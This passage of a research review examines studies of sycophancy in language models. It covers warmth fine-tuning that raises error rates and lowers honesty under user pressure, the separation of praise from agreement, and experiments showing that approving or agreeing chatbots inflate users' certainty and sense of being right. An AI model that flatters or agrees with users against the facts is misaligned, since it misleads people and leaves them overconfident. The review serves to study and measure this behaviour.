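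Fine-tuning can damage a model whatever the new data contain, so Ibrahim and colleagues checked for other causes of the added errors. The warm models did about as well as the originals on standard tests of broad knowledge and mathematics, except that Llama 8B lost 8.6 points on the knowledge test. They also refused harmful requests about as often as the originals. Their answers were shorter, averaging 734 characters against 877, but adjusting for length only reduced the increase in errors from 7.43 to 6.99 points.

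In the most important check, the researchers fine-tuned three of the models on the same conversations with the answers rewritten in a direct, neutral style. Depending on the model and condition, the error rates of these "cold" models ranged from 3 points above the originals' to 13 points below, and they were lower than the warm models' in every condition. This suggests that fine-tuning on these conversations was not harmful in itself.

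But a cold style can also affect accuracy. If fine-tuning lowers a model's accuracy by five points and a concise style raises it by five, the cold model will look unharmed. In *Empathy Is Not the Scapegoat for Declines in Factuality and Reliability*, Shi, Mehreen and colleagues (2026) ran the missing comparison by fine-tuning models on the original answers, without any rewriting. They used 15,870 conversations from the same kind of source and three models of about 8 billion parameters. The table averages the change in the models' scores on general knowledge, common misconceptions and medicine, three of the four subjects in the *Nature* study.

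| Model | After training on the original answers | After training on warm rewrites |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | −4.3 points | −6.0 points |
| Qwen3 8B | −5.7 points | −6.3 points |
| DeepSeek-R1 8B | −9.0 points | −5.3 points |

Training on unaltered answers harmed the models nearly as much as training on warm ones, and it harmed DeepSeek more. Shi and colleagues attribute this to a mismatch between the long conversations used for training and the single questions used for testing. They make a strong case that, for these small models, much of the loss has nothing to do with warmth.

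Shi and colleagues' results don't refute the *Nature* findings, though. They scored the medical questions and the misconceptions as multiple choice, which leaves little room for tone to affect an answer. Ibrahim and colleagues' warm models also did well on a multiple-choice test, and made their extra mistakes when answering in free text. Only the general-knowledge test in Shi and colleagues' comparison allowed free answers. On that test, the warm versions of Llama and Qwen each lost 4 points more than the versions trained on the original answers, although the warm version of DeepSeek lost 9 points less.

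Shi and colleagues' test of agreement is also inconclusive, because the untrained models already gave the sycophantic answer more than 90% of the time, which left little room for warmth to increase the rate. They also tested honesty by measuring whether a model contradicts its own beliefs under pressure. Warm training on a smaller dataset that matched the tests lowered honesty in all three models, from 50% to 27% for Llama. But with the longer conversations, the warm models scored higher than those trained on the original answers. The honesty test has only 125 items and the two datasets produced opposite results, so these results are weak evidence for or against a link between warmth and dishonesty.

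So far, there is good evidence that warm training is worse than cold training, but the evidence that it is worse than any other fine-tuning is mixed. The most useful next experiment would train a large model on neutral, warm and cold versions of the same answers and test each resulting model in free text.

### Whether the rewrites softened the content

The warm data could also have misled the models in another way. GPT-4o was told to preserve every factual detail, but also to provide "gentle comfort, especially with challenging or complicated information". A rewrite could follow both instructions and still weaken the message. For instance, "You need to see a doctor today" might become "Try not to worry, but it could be a good idea to get this checked". A model trained on many such answers would learn to understate, and its errors would come from changed content.

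The researchers compared 50 rewrites with the originals by hand. By the usual statistical rule, even if all 50 were faithful, up to about 6% of the full set, or about 220 answers, could be faulty. Subtle softening is also harder to spot than a changed fact.

Softened content is unlikely to be the whole explanation. Ibrahim and colleagues seem to have made the cold training data by removing the warmth from the warm rewrites. If so, any facts lost in the warm rewrites would also be missing from the cold ones, yet training on the cold ones did little or no harm. The cold rewrites could still have removed some of the soft wording, so this is stronger evidence against missing facts as the cause than against missing urgency.

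They also made models warmer by putting similar instructions in the system prompt instead of training on rewritten data. Qwen 32B's error rate then rose by 4 points on plain questions and by 9 points when the user stated a false belief. Softened training examples cannot explain this increase, since the method used no rewritten data. But the same prompt made Llama 70B about 4 points more accurate on plain questions and left its accuracy roughly unchanged when the user stated a false belief.

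Shi and colleagues found similar contrasts with warmth prompts. A prompt based on the one in the *Nature* study reduced GPT-4o-mini's general knowledge score from 73% to 62%. It raised Llama 8B's mathematics score from 39% to 65%, perhaps because any detailed prompt helped that model to reason, but halved its medical reasoning score. Asking for warmth clearly can make a model less accurate, but the effect varies by model and subject.

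### How separate habits can change together

The steering experiments and the *Nature* study are compatible, because a model can store two habits separately while training changes both. In the invented example above, suppose that praise appears only in answers that also agree, and that all the other answers contain neither. The difference in means is then

> (3, 2) − (1, 0) = (2, 2)

which points halfway between praise and agreement. Steering along it would increase both, and training on such answers would probably have a similar effect. Vennemeyer and colleagues explain in much the same way why earlier researchers could steer "sycophancy" as if it were a single thing.

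Training on examples that contain only warmth might still increase agreement. If training draws out a character from human writing, as Marks and colleagues propose, examples of comforting prose might bring out a character who also avoids contradicting people. Ibrahim and colleagues suggest that models may have learned the conflict between warmth and honesty from human conversations, or from raters who rewarded warmth over correctness, but they haven't tested either explanation.

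Shah, Mishra and Silpasuwanchai (2026), in *Too Nice to Tell the Truth*, offer some support for the idea about characters. They had 13 small models play 275 characters, from confrontational critics to accommodating mediators, and asked each character to respond to 4,950 opinions, with prompts such as "Don't you agree?" In nine of the models, the more agreeable characters agreed with users more often. The correlation reached 0.87 in Llama 3.1 8B but was −0.48 in GPT-OSS 20B, the largest model.

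Part of this result is true by definition. The agreeableness questionnaire includes a question about whether a character prefers to avoid conflict, and a character who does will naturally agree more. The result is weak evidence about characters who are kind but frank. The prompts also concerned opinions, so agreeing was not necessarily an error.

The same experiment gives a reason to doubt that friendly characters are the main problem. In the nine models that showed the correlation, the average character agreed with users less than the model did with no character. Llama 3.1 8B agreed 36% of the time by default and 5% of the time on average when playing a character. Giving a model a distinct personality may therefore reduce its agreement overall, even if a more agreeable personality reduces it less.

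Jain, Yost and Abdullah (2026), in *Gotta Catch them all*, looked for different kinds of sycophantic character inside a model. They put Gemma 2 9B in 948 situations involving social pressure and instructed it to be warm and accommodating, to flatter for approval, to avoid conflict, or to be neutral. A simple classifier could use the model's internal state to tell the four conditions apart perfectly. But the three sycophantic characters shared one dominant direction and relied largely on the same attention heads, the components that move information between words.

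The flatterer in this experiment was supposed to agree with users as well as compliment them, so one would expect its internal state to resemble those of the other agreeing characters. The resemblance is therefore weak evidence against the finding that praise has a direction of its own. Vennemeyer and colleagues' experiment is a better test of whether praise can be separated from agreement, because it varied the two independently. Jain and colleagues' perfect separation is also weaker evidence than it appears, since each condition had different instructions. Without those instructions, a classifier still identified the type of sycophancy 96.7% of the time from the situation alone, but the situations were also worded differently.

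In their study, a judge model that read only the answers users see identified the condition 57.8% of the time, and flattery was the main visible clue. Developers who delete compliments may therefore remove the most noticeable sign of sycophancy and leave the agreement in place. The steering results point to the same risk, because reducing praise in Qwen3-30B did not reduce its agreement with false claims.

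### Disagreeing in a friendly way

People often disagree in a friendly way. Psychologists use the term "conversational receptiveness" for language that shows a willingness to engage with another view, for example by acknowledging it, hedging one's own claims and pointing out common ground. "I can see why you like the poem, but I think it has serious flaws" is receptive without praising the reader or sharing their opinion.

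Isley, Gaebler and colleagues (2026), in *Receptiveness, Not Sycophancy*, tested whether researchers' measures can distinguish a receptive manner from deference. They had a model write more receptive versions of Reddit comments telling people they had behaved badly. The verdict stayed the same in 97.9% of cases, but the rewrites scored much higher on common measures of social sycophancy, which count validation, indirectness and a positive tone. Researchers who find that friendlier answers score as more sycophantic on such measures may therefore have counted the friendliness itself as sycophancy. The *Nature* study avoids this problem because it counted wrong answers.

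To measure deference itself, Isley and colleagues described each conflict to a model twice, once in the user's own words and once as a neutral account of other people. They then checked which version led to a more lenient judgement of the user:

> deference = ½ + ½ × (share of cases judged more leniently − share judged more harshly)

A score of 0.5 means that the user's point of view makes no difference on balance. When the researchers told Claude Sonnet 5 to be more receptive, its score rose from 0.47 to 0.56, which means it favoured the user more often than it disfavoured them, by 12 percentage points. Gemini 3.7 Flash went from 0.49 to 0.54. An instruction about manner changed the models' judgements, much as the warmth prompt did with Qwen.

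The researchers then had the model write its answer first and use a separate tool to rephrase it while keeping the original judgement. Claude's deference score was now 0.48 and Gemini's 0.50, although both had become much more receptive. The test covered only 200 moral conflicts, and a different kind of pressure might still sway the models. But it is the clearest demonstration that a system can change its tone without changing its conclusion, and that asking for the judgement and the tone at once is a poor way to do it.

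Cheung and Yang (2026), in *Low-Agreeableness Persona Conditioning for Safe LLM Fine-Tuning*, found that better training data can also weaken the link between warmth and compliance. They rewrote users' messages to be more disagreeable and paired them with warm, calming replies. Models trained on these examples stayed warm but produced harmful material less often than models with ordinary warmth training. Their internal directions for warmth and compliance also seemed to overlap less. The study examined compliance with harmful requests rather than agreement with false claims, but it suggests that the link depends on the examples a model learns from.

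Praise may still be difficult to separate from agreement and error in longer conversations. *FIGS* (2026) describes a test that scores yielding to the user separately from appropriate validation. Under pressure, models either gave in or, when told to put accuracy first, became cold and paternalistic.

Nobody has yet run the most direct test of whether training a model to give praise by default makes its instructions less accurate. Researchers would train one model on how-to answers with added compliments and another on the same answers without them, then count the mistakes in each model's instructions. If both models made equally many mistakes, developers could treat the compliments as only a matter of tone and truthfulness.

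## What praise and affirmation do to readers' trust and judgement

Compliments may change how readers use a model's instructions, even if they don't make the instructions less accurate. Someone who asks why a radiator is cold and is told "Great question" might follow the steps for bleeding it without checking them, or feel surer of their own theory that the pump is faulty. More trust can help readers who would otherwise doubt correct instructions. The danger is poor calibration, in which readers' confidence in the advice, or in themselves, doesn't match how likely either is to be right.

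Researchers describe most of the relevant experiments as studies of sycophancy or flattery, but some varied the compliments, while others varied whether the chatbot approved of what a person had done or agreed with their opinion. If people trust a chatbot more after it takes their side in a family quarrel, it doesn't follow that "Great question" would have the same effect.

### Flattery that people knew was empty

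*Silicon sycophants* (Fogg and Nass, 1997) reports the oldest of the experiments, and one of those that come closest to isolating praise. In it, 41 people worked with a computer that gave them sincere praise, generic feedback, or praise they knew was unrelated to how well they had done. Participants thought of an animal, and the computer tried to guess it by asking yes-or-no questions, according to *コンピュータのメッセージがユーザーの気分と行為選択に及ぼす効果*, a Japanese article on how computers' messages affect people's moods and choices.

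People who received the empty praise reported a better mood than those who received generic feedback. They also thought they had performed better, and they rated the interaction and the computer more highly. They responded much like people who received sincere praise, even though they knew the praise meant nothing. This counts against the view that readers discount a compliment once they recognise it as a formula. Claire similarly enjoyed ChatGPT's approval while rolling her eyes.

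The experiment provides little evidence about trust in advice, because the computer was playing a guessing game. Its closest measure of confidence calibration was people's view of their own performance, which rose after feedback that gave them no reason to change it. The experiment was also too small to show that sincere and empty praise work equally well. With about 14 people in each group, it would usually miss any difference smaller than about one standard deviation.

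Research on flattery between people suggests that it can improve someone's mood without making them easier to influence. According to the Japanese article, flattery improves people's mood even when they know it is false. It also makes them like the flatterer and accept that person's requests more readily, but not when the flatterer is obviously trying to win favour. A reader might therefore enjoy a chatbot's compliments without becoming more willing to follow its instructions.

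### Compliments from a chatbot that changes its mind

Sun and Wang (2025) varied compliments and agreement separately in *Be Friendly, Not Friends*, the study that the University of Florida page summarises. Their 224 participants discussed driverless cars with a version of GPT-4o for about six minutes on average. Every chatbot began with a balanced overview and drew on the same background material. Some then moved towards the participant's opinion, and others kept presenting both sides. Half of each kind used a warm tone with compliments such as "That's an excellent point!", and the rest used a neutral, professional style.

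Participants rated how authentic the chatbot seemed, where 7 is the most authentic.

| | Kept presenting both sides | Moved to the participant's opinion |
|---|---|---|
| Complimentary | 4.03 | 3.55 |
| Neutral | 3.71 | 4.09 |

Compliments seem to have helped the balanced chatbot and hurt the one that shifted to agree with the user. One participant called the complimentary, agreeing version "VERY disingenuous" and compared it to a yes-man. Another, whose chatbot came to agree with him without complimenting him, took this as a sign that he was making good points. Agreement may therefore be more persuasive when compliments don't draw attention to it.

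The evidence for this pattern is moderate. The interaction between compliments and agreement is statistically significant, but the reported standard errors suggest that no single pair of neighbouring cells in the table differs clearly.

The effects on trust are also less direct than the paper's summary implies. Participants felt more "social presence", a sense of dealing with somebody, when the chatbot was complimentary (4.10 against 3.56), and those who felt more of it trusted the chatbot more. Sun and Wang estimate that, by increasing social presence, compliments raised trust in the chatbot's competence by 0.16 points and emotional trust by 0.27. Those estimates depend on the assumption that social presence causes trust. But participants rated both after the same conversation, and those who already trusted the chatbot may have felt more social presence as a result.

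Comparing the two balanced chatbots tests the effect of praise alone. Among participants who began with an opinion, 60.4% kept or strengthened it after talking to the complimentary version and 57.1% after talking to the neutral one. With roughly 56 people per group, that gap could easily be due to chance. Agreement made a larger difference, and the neutral chatbot that changed its position to match the participant's had the highest figure, at 72.9%. Overall, the conversations did not significantly change attitudes to driverless cars.

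Even this comparison doesn't isolate praise. The chatbot's instructions listed "You're absolutely right!" as a compliment, though it expresses agreement, and the neutral version was more formal as well as less flattering. Participants also barely noticed the difference in manner, rating the complimentary chatbots 4.97 for qualities such as warmth and encouragement and the neutral ones 4.81. Sun and Wang report this gap as statistically clear, which is hard to reconcile with their standard errors of 0.11. A larger difference in manner might have produced stronger effects.

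Agreement can reduce trust when readers can see that it is wrong. *Flattering to Deceive* (2024) tested agreement with factual errors rather than praise. In a task with 100 participants, those who used the sycophantic model relied on it only 58% of the time, and their stated trust fell, while stated trust in the comparison group rose. Personal disputes are different because readers have no known answer to check the model's response against.

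### Approval of what people have done

The most influential experiments on affirmation concern such disputes. In their *Science* study, Cheng and colleagues first measured how often 11 models approved of users' actions, and reported that they did so "49% more often than humans". Stanford University's *AI overly affirms users asking for personal advice* repeats the figure, and Scientific American's *AI chatbots are suck-ups, and that may be affecting your relationships* gives "48 percent more" for general advice. Most readers would take these figures as relative increases, so that if people approved 39% of the time, an increase of 49% would put the models at 58%.

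The figures are differences in percentage points. In the counts that Cheng and colleagues published with an earlier version of the paper, human advisers approved in 39.1% of general advice cases and the models in about 87% on average, a gap of 48 points. The models therefore approved more than twice as often. For the Reddit posts, the models approved in 51% of cases, but there is no ratio to calculate because the researchers chose posts whose writers the community had judged to be in the wrong, which set the human rate at zero.

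These rates cover only answers that clearly approved or clearly didn't, because human coders could not reliably tell implicit approval from neutrality. On general advice, that excluded between 57% and 86% of each model's answers. Of all answers, GPT-5 explicitly approved in 39%, human advisers in 12% and Mistral 7B in 11%. Most models still approved more often than people, but the size of the gap depends heavily on how one treats unclear answers.

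Cheng and colleagues then ran three experiments with 2,405 people to test how approval affects readers. In two of them, participants imagined being in the wrong in a dispute, then read an answer that either approved or disapproved of such behaviour. In one scenario, a man announces his wife's pregnancy at the home of a sister-in-law who had a miscarriage three weeks earlier. In the third experiment, participants discussed a real conflict of their own with a chatbot over eight turns. The table gives the estimated effect of approval compared with disapproval, in points on scales that run up to 7.

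| Outcome | Imagined dispute, tone varied (804 people) | Imagined dispute, supposed author varied (801 people) | Own conflict, live chat (800 people) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Feeling in the right | +2.07 | +1.55 | +1.03 |
| Willingness to repair the relationship | −1.34 | −1.04 | −0.49 |
| Rated quality of the answer | +0.64 | +0.90 | +0.46 |
| Trust in the adviser's ability | +0.47 | +0.68 | +0.43 |
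| Trust in the adviser's integrity | +0.61 | +0.68 | +0.45 |
| Likelihood of returning | +0.83 | +0.96 | +0.61 |

Approval changed people's view of their own conduct more than their opinion of the adviser. When participants wrote to the other person in the dispute, 50% of those who had read approval apologised or admitted fault, compared with 75% of those who had read disapproval. The effects were weaker for real conflicts, perhaps because people had already made up their minds.

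In the live chat, the comparison chatbot had instructions to treat the user's actions as "unreasonable, unjustified, and morally unacceptable", so the gap between the groups combines the effects of approval and disapproval. The experiments can't show how people would have felt with no verdict. Cheng and colleagues left out a neutral version because participants often read neutral answers as approval. The two chatbots also gave people different things to think about, since the disapproving one raised another person's perspective much more often than the approving one, which did so in fewer than 10% of its replies.

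### What the test of tone can show

In the first of the three experiments, GPT-4o also rewrote each answer in the voice of a close friend while keeping its content. The friendly wording made no clear difference to how right people felt or how willing they were to repair the relationship, so a developer is unlikely to undo the effect of approval by making it sound drier. Lee described this result to reporters.

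The experiment removed warmth and left the endorsement in place, but the approving answers contained praise in both styles. In the published example about the pregnancy, the plain version calls the husband "thoughtful" and the friendly one says that his care "shows a lot of empathy". Because praise stayed roughly constant when the tone changed, the result can't be used to judge the effect of praise. To learn about default praise, researchers would have to add compliments to sound advice.

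Tone seemed to affect how much approval raised trust in the adviser's integrity. Approval raised it by 0.61 points in the plain style, but the estimates imply a gain of only about 0.04 in the friendly style. If that is right, a friendly adviser can tell people they are wrong and be trusted nearly as much as a friendly adviser that takes their side. The result is fragile, because the margin of error for the difference between the styles almost includes zero, and no other outcome clearly showed the same effect.

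Participants' stated trust was a poor guide to how much approval influenced them. In the second experiment, some participants believed a person had written the answer, and others believed an AI had. Those who believed it was an AI trusted the writer less and rated the answer lower, but the writer's approval affected their judgement just as much. Surveys in which users say they don't trust a chatbot are therefore weak evidence that its approval doesn't affect them.

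After the live chat, participants wrote a short reflection. According to the earlier version of the paper by Cheng and colleagues, 7% of those who had used the approving chatbot mentioned objectivity or fairness, compared with 8% of those who had used the disapproving one. Stanford University reported this as participants finding the two chatbots objective at the same rate, and suggested that users can't tell when a chatbot is too agreeable. The percentages don't establish that, because more than nine in ten people in each group didn't mention objectivity or fairness.

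### Approval compared with impartiality

*Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* includes the neutral comparison that the *Science* study lacks. Its affirming and impartial assistants both ran on GPT-4o, and a second step deleted validating language from the impartial assistant's answers. In one experiment, 391 people discussed a personal situation with one of the two. The affirming assistant scored 0.73 standard deviations higher on esteem support, which includes recognising a person's strengths, and 0.54 higher on emotional support. The two groups did not clearly differ in how much useful information they felt they had received.

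A longer trial assigned 1,364 people to an affirming, neutral or challenging chatbot, or to none. Those with a chatbot had 12 conversations about personal matters over three weeks. Compared with the neutral group, the affirming group found the conversations more helpful and was more inclined to act on the advice. Both groups still preferred asking friends and family to asking the chatbot, but this preference was 0.37 points weaker in the affirming group on a seven-point scale. The affirming group also became slightly less satisfied with their social lives (5.51 against 5.70), although they spent no less time with other people.

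Affirmation changed judgement less than it changed trust. Participants in the affirming group were no more certain of their views than those in the neutral group, no less intellectually humble, and not clearly more likely to consider themselves better than average. In a separate experiment with 1,099 people, compared with a neutral conversation, a single affirming conversation about a conflict did not make participants blame the other person more or consider that person's perspective less. These outcomes aren't identical to those in the *Science* study, but they suggest that some of the large effects there came from the disapproval in the comparison group.

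When 500 participants compared unlabelled versions of all three chatbots, 54.6% most wanted to continue with the affirming one. They tended to say that it understood them best and was easy to talk to, but they were no more likely than those who chose another chatbot to say that theirs gave the most useful advice. So the preference for affirmation in personal conversations is partly a preference for company, which matters much less to someone following instructions for a repair.

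### More certain, but no closer to the truth

*Sycophantic chatbots inflate people's perceptions that they are "better than average"* (Hedrih, 2026) describes three experiments by Rathje and colleagues on political opinions, each with 1,019 to 1,183 participants. After talking to a chatbot that supported their views, people became more extreme and more certain, and rated themselves more favourably against the average person on desirable traits. They became less extreme and less certain after talking to one that questioned their views. When the researchers asked directly about bias, participants considered the supportive chatbots unbiased and the disagreeable ones highly biased. This is much better evidence that people fail to notice agreement than the count of written reflections in the *Science* study.

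The third experiment separated validation from information. Some supportive chatbots supplied facts that favored the participant's view, while others only validated it. The one-sided facts accounted for most of the increase in extremity and certainty, and validation accounted for most of the enjoyment. A compliment contains no facts about the subject, so default praise may likewise make an answer more pleasant without making readers much surer of their opinions. However, the validation in the experiment included agreement, and being sure of a political opinion is different from being sure that one has written a good essay.

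In *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI*, Batista and Griffiths (2026) use a four-step model to explain how one-sided information can mislead even a person who reasons perfectly.

1. A person sees some initial evidence, d₀, and gives each possible explanation h a probability, p(h | d₀).
2. The person picks an explanation, h*, with those probabilities, and tells the chatbot about it.
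3. An unbiased chatbot replies with a new example, d₁, drawn from the world as it really is. A sycophantic chatbot draws the example from the world as it would be if h* were true.
4. The person assumes that the example is unbiased and updates by Bayes' rule, the standard rule for revising probabilities:

> p(h | d₀, d₁) ∝ p(d₁ | h) × p(h | d₀)

An invented example shows the effect. Somebody has to guess the rule behind the numbers 2-4-6, and thinks there is a 60% chance that it is "goes up by two" and a 40% chance that it is "any three even numbers". The true rule is "any three even numbers", and one such triple in ten happens to go up by two. The person tells a sycophantic chatbot that the numbers go up by two, and it offers 8-10-12. The new probability of "goes up by two" is

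> (0.6 × 1) / (0.6 × 1 + 0.4 × 0.1) ≈ 0.94

After another such example, it is above 99%. An unbiased chatbot would usually have offered something like 2-8-14, which disproves the guess at once.

Across many people, the sycophantic chatbot's examples leave the average belief in "goes up by two" at 60%. The 60% who guess this rule become 94% confident in it. Of the 40% who guess "any three even numbers", a tenth see a triple that goes up by two and also become 94% confident in that rule, while the rest drop to zero. Batista and Griffiths prove that the average stays the same in general. Individuals grow more certain of whatever they guessed, but the group as a whole gets no closer to the truth.

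In a test of the idea, 557 people played this game with GPT-5.1 for three rounds and rated their confidence from 0 to 100. The true rule was that all three numbers had to be even.

| How the chatbot chose its examples | Found the rule | Change in confidence |
|---|---|---|
| At random from even numbers | 29.5% | −56.8 |
| To contradict the person's guess | 14.1% | −20.6 |
| To fit the person's guess | 8.4% | +9.5 |
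| However it liked, with no special instructions | 5.9% | +5.4 |

About 94% of the ordinary chatbot's users ended with a wrong answer, yet on average they were more confident than when they began. Its results were statistically equivalent to those of the chatbot that gave examples fitting people's guesses. Random examples made people much less confident, which was appropriate for the 70% who still hadn't found the rule. The evidence on confidence is stronger than the evidence on discovery. Examples that fitted the guess led to fewer discoveries than examples that contradicted it, but the difference wasn't statistically clear. More people dropped out of the random group before giving a final rating, which makes its average rating less reliable.

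A fifth group, the most relevant to praise, used a chatbot instructed to validate people's thinking enthusiastically and make them feel intelligent, but not told which examples to choose. In this group, 11.8% found the rule, about twice the rate with the ordinary chatbot, though with roughly 100 people per group the gap could be chance. The added enthusiasm showed no sign of making the rule harder to discover. The paper doesn't test whether it made people more confident than the ordinary chatbot did, and because the model chose its own examples, the information people received may have changed along with the praise.

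Batista and Griffiths's model does not include compliments, but its logic extends to them if readers overestimate how closely praise follows quality. In the earlier example of the editor and the language model, a student who trusts the language model's nearly automatic praise as much as the editor's will put the chance that a praised draft is strong at 80%, when it is about 51%. If the student treats a second compliment as independent evidence, the estimate rises to 94%. Praise alone would then have made the student overconfident, but nobody appears to have measured this effect.

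Beginners may be especially easy to mislead, since they have the most trouble checking an answer. *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* cites an experiment by Bo and colleagues (2026), *Invisible saboteurs*, in which sycophantic models misled novices who were solving problems. Whether praise helps novices learn is a separate question.

### The missing experiment on praise alone

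A computer's praise can improve people's mood and their opinions of the computer and their own performance, even when they know the praise is empty and the advice stays the same. This finding comes from a 1997 experiment in which 41 people played a guessing game. In another experiment, compliments from a balanced chatbot had no clear effect on how authentic it seemed or on whether people's opinions about driverless cars hardened. Neither experiment used how-to answers, and neither showed that "Great question" makes readers more likely to follow bad instructions.

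An experiment could settle the matter by fixing the advice in advance. Participants would first produce something, such as a plan for a simple repair, so that there was something to praise. They would then read a prepared answer that was correct for some people and contained a plausible mistake for others. At random, the answer would open with one of four things:

- nothing
- a neutral sentence, such as "Here are the steps"
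- a warm sentence without praise, such as "I hope this gets the house cosy again"
- praise, such as "This is a strong plan"

The neutral sentence would control for length, and the warm one would help separate the effect of praise from that of friendliness. None of the openings would include agreement with any claim about how the repair works. Because the researchers would assign praise at random, it would carry no information about the plan, so any change it caused in readers' confidence in their own work would be unjustified.

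Participants would then state how likely the instructions were to be right, decide whether to follow them, and have the chance to check them at a small cost. Their actual choices matter because the *Science* study found that stated trust and influence can differ. Researchers could score each person's confidence with the Brier score:

> score = (confidence − outcome)²

The table shows how the average score would change if praise raised every reader's confidence from 70% to 80%. The outcome is 1 if the instructions are right and 0 if they are wrong, and a lower score is better.

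| Share of answers that are right | Average score without praise | Average score with praise |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 0.13 | 0.10 |
| 50% | 0.29 | 0.34 |

Whether more trust helps or harms readers depends on how reliable the model is. Researchers would therefore need to report praise's effect on confidence separately for right and wrong answers. If praise raised confidence in both equally, readers would trust the model more without getting any better at telling good advice from bad.

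The experiment would have to be much larger than most praise experiments so far. If people's confidence ratings have a standard deviation of 25 points, detecting a five-point difference between two versions of an answer with 80% probability takes about 400 people per version. Testing four openings, each with a right and a wrong answer, would take about 3,200 people if each person reads one answer. Some participants should also return over several weeks, because a reader who has seen "This is a strong plan" fifty times may no longer respond to it as they did the first time.

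## Whether praise helps learners and makes feedback more useful

Praise might help readers learn by keeping them at work after a mistake, even if it makes some of them overconfident. Psychologists tested this idea on children long before language models wrote instructional text, and found that the effect depends on what is praised and on whether the child then fails at something.

### Praise for being clever and praise for working hard

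In the best-known experiment, from *Praise for Intelligence Can Undermine Children's Motivation and Performance* (1998), Mueller and Dweck gave 128 children aged 10 to 12 a set of ten visual puzzles. The experimenters told all the children that they had done very well and had a really high score, whatever they had actually scored. One group also heard "You must be smart at these problems" (person praise), and another heard "You must have worked hard at these problems" (process praise). A third group heard nothing more. All the children then tried a much harder set and heard that they had done a lot worse. Finally, they tried a third set as difficult as the first.

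| | "You must be smart" | Nothing added | "You must have worked hard" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Preferred problems that would make them look good to ones they would learn from | 67% | About half | 8% |
| Wanted to take the problems home, after failing (1–6) | 3.25 | 4.30 | 4.53 |
| Enjoyed the problems, after failing (1–6) | 4.11 | 4.52 | 4.89 |
| Change in score from the first set to the third | −0.92 | +0.13 | +1.21 |

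Mueller and Dweck's explanation is that children who learn to see success as proof of intelligence will see failure as proof that they lack it. The children praised for intelligence did blame their failure more on lack of ability, and less on lack of effort, than those praised for hard work. A second experiment, with 51 children, left out the failure. The three groups were then about equal in how much they enjoyed the puzzles and wanted to continue, but those praised for intelligence still preferred problems that would make them look good.

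Every child in the experiment heard that they had done very well, so it compares two additions to a compliment and can't show whether praise is better than no praise. The effect is also surprisingly large for a single sentence. On the last set of puzzles, the gap between the groups that heard these additions was about 1.35 standard deviations, more than most teaching methods are likely to achieve.

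Mueller and Dweck found the same pattern in several further experiments, some with only about 16 children per group. In ASCD's *The Perils and Promises of Praise*, Dweck tells teachers that the harm appears consistently from age four to adolescence. But Li and Bates (2019) ran versions of the experiment with several hundred Chinese schoolchildren and found little or no support for the underlying theory that believing ability can grow helps children cope with failure. Even *Mueller & Dweck (1998) Classic Study* (2020), a blog post that defends the original work, accepts that some of the criticism is justified. An effect in the reported direction is plausible, but its size is doubtful.

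Kamins and Dweck (1999), in *Person Versus Process Praise and Criticism*, also tested outcome praise, the most common type in language models' answers. They had 64 children aged about five act out scenes with dolls. In the first four scenes, the child's doll did a job well and a teacher doll praised it. Some children heard person praise such as "You're a good girl", some the outcome praise "That's the right way to do it", and others process praise such as "You must have tried really hard". In later scenes the doll made mistakes, and in the last it built a Lego house without windows.

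On a scale from 0 to 5, the children rated the windowless house 1.97 on average after person praise, 3.25 after outcome praise and 3.48 after process praise. Children given person praise also thought less of themselves and were less inclined to try again than children given process praise. The three groups had given similar ratings before the mistakes, so the difference again appeared only after a setback.

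Ratings of the house were almost as high after outcome praise as after process praise, but only 12 children received outcome praise, too few to show that the two work equally well. Outcome praise looked worse on another measure, because children who heard it were about as likely as those who heard person praise to believe that mistakes show someone is bad.

These results suggest that chatbot compliments are riskiest when they describe the reader, as in "You're obviously a very practical person". If the radiator is still cold after an hour, the reader may conclude that they are not practical after all. This extrapolates from studies of children with puzzles and dolls to an adult fixing a radiator, and nobody appears to have tested it. "Great question" carries much less of this risk because it praises the question rather than the reader.

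### What a compliment tells the learner

According to Henderlong and Lepper's 2002 review of research on praise and children's motivation, children must find praise sincere for it to help. It should also credit causes they can control, leave them feeling that the work is their own choice, set standards they can reach, and rely little on comparison with other children. Corpus and Good (2020) likewise stress that praise affects children's views of why they are doing a task and why they succeeded.

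Default praise is most likely to fail by seeming insincere, since a reader who sees the same compliment on every answer has little reason to believe it. Praise for something trivial can even be insulting. Dweck (1999), in *Caution–Praise Can Be Dangerous*, warns that students may take praise as a sign that the teacher has a low opinion of their ability.

A second objection is that much praise contains nothing a learner can use. *Can We Trust LLMs as a Tutor for Our Students?* (Herklotz, Ippisch and Haensch, 2025) describes Hattie and Timperley's 2007 model of feedback as the most cited in the field. In that model, good feedback tells learners what they are aiming for, how they are doing, and what to do next. Feedback can address the task, the process of doing it, the learner's ability to monitor their own work, or the learner as a person. Hattie and Timperley consider feedback about the person,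 which is usually praise, rarely effective because it "too often deflects attention from the task". "You're brilliant" gives learners at most a vague idea of how they are doing, and doesn't tell them what to aim for or what to do next.

Guidance for human tutors is similar. *How Can I Improve?* (Lin, Gurung and colleagues, 2024) describes effective praise as sincere, earned, specific, given right after the student's action, free of repeated phrases such as "great job", and focused on the learning process rather than innate ability. The paper also presents a system that highlights the praise in a trainee tutor's reply and explains what to change. If a trainee writes "You are doing great", the system identifies this as praise for the outcome and prompts the trainee to try again with praise for effort or process.

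Here is how a tutor might apply these rules to the problem about average speed. A student first answers 45 miles an hour, checks the answer with an imaginary 60-mile journey each way, and corrects it to 40. An empty compliment would be:

> Great job! You're really good at this!

Specific feedback on the process could be:

> You checked your first answer with a 60-mile journey and found that 120 miles took three hours, so you saw that the slow leg counts for more. You could try the same check on the next question, where the two legs have different lengths.

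The second version tells the student what worked, why it worked and where to use it next. Corpus and Lepper (2007) suggest that specific process praise may motivate children more because they can apply the same strategy to similar problems. A tutor can write such praise only after seeing the student's working. A model that sees only "40" would have to guess, and a guess such as "You must have worked hard" may be false if the student found the question easy.

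The rewritten version never says that the student did well, so very little praise remains in it. Its value may therefore come from the information rather than the approval, in which case a model could drop the compliments without making its feedback less useful. In the experiments with children, however, "You must have worked hard" seemed to help even though it doesn't explain how to solve a puzzle, which suggests that praise can help without that kind of information.

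The evidence for the tutoring rules is also uneven. Lin and colleagues tested whether GPT models could identify types of praise, but not whether students learn more from tutors who follow the rules. A later version of the work, *Improving Automated Feedback Systems for Tutor Training in Low-Resource Scenarios* (Xu, Lin and colleagues, 2025), ranks process praise above outcome praise and puts person praise last. Kamins and Dweck's results support ranking person praise last much better than they support ranking process praise above outcome praise.

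### Feedback that students like and feedback that teaches

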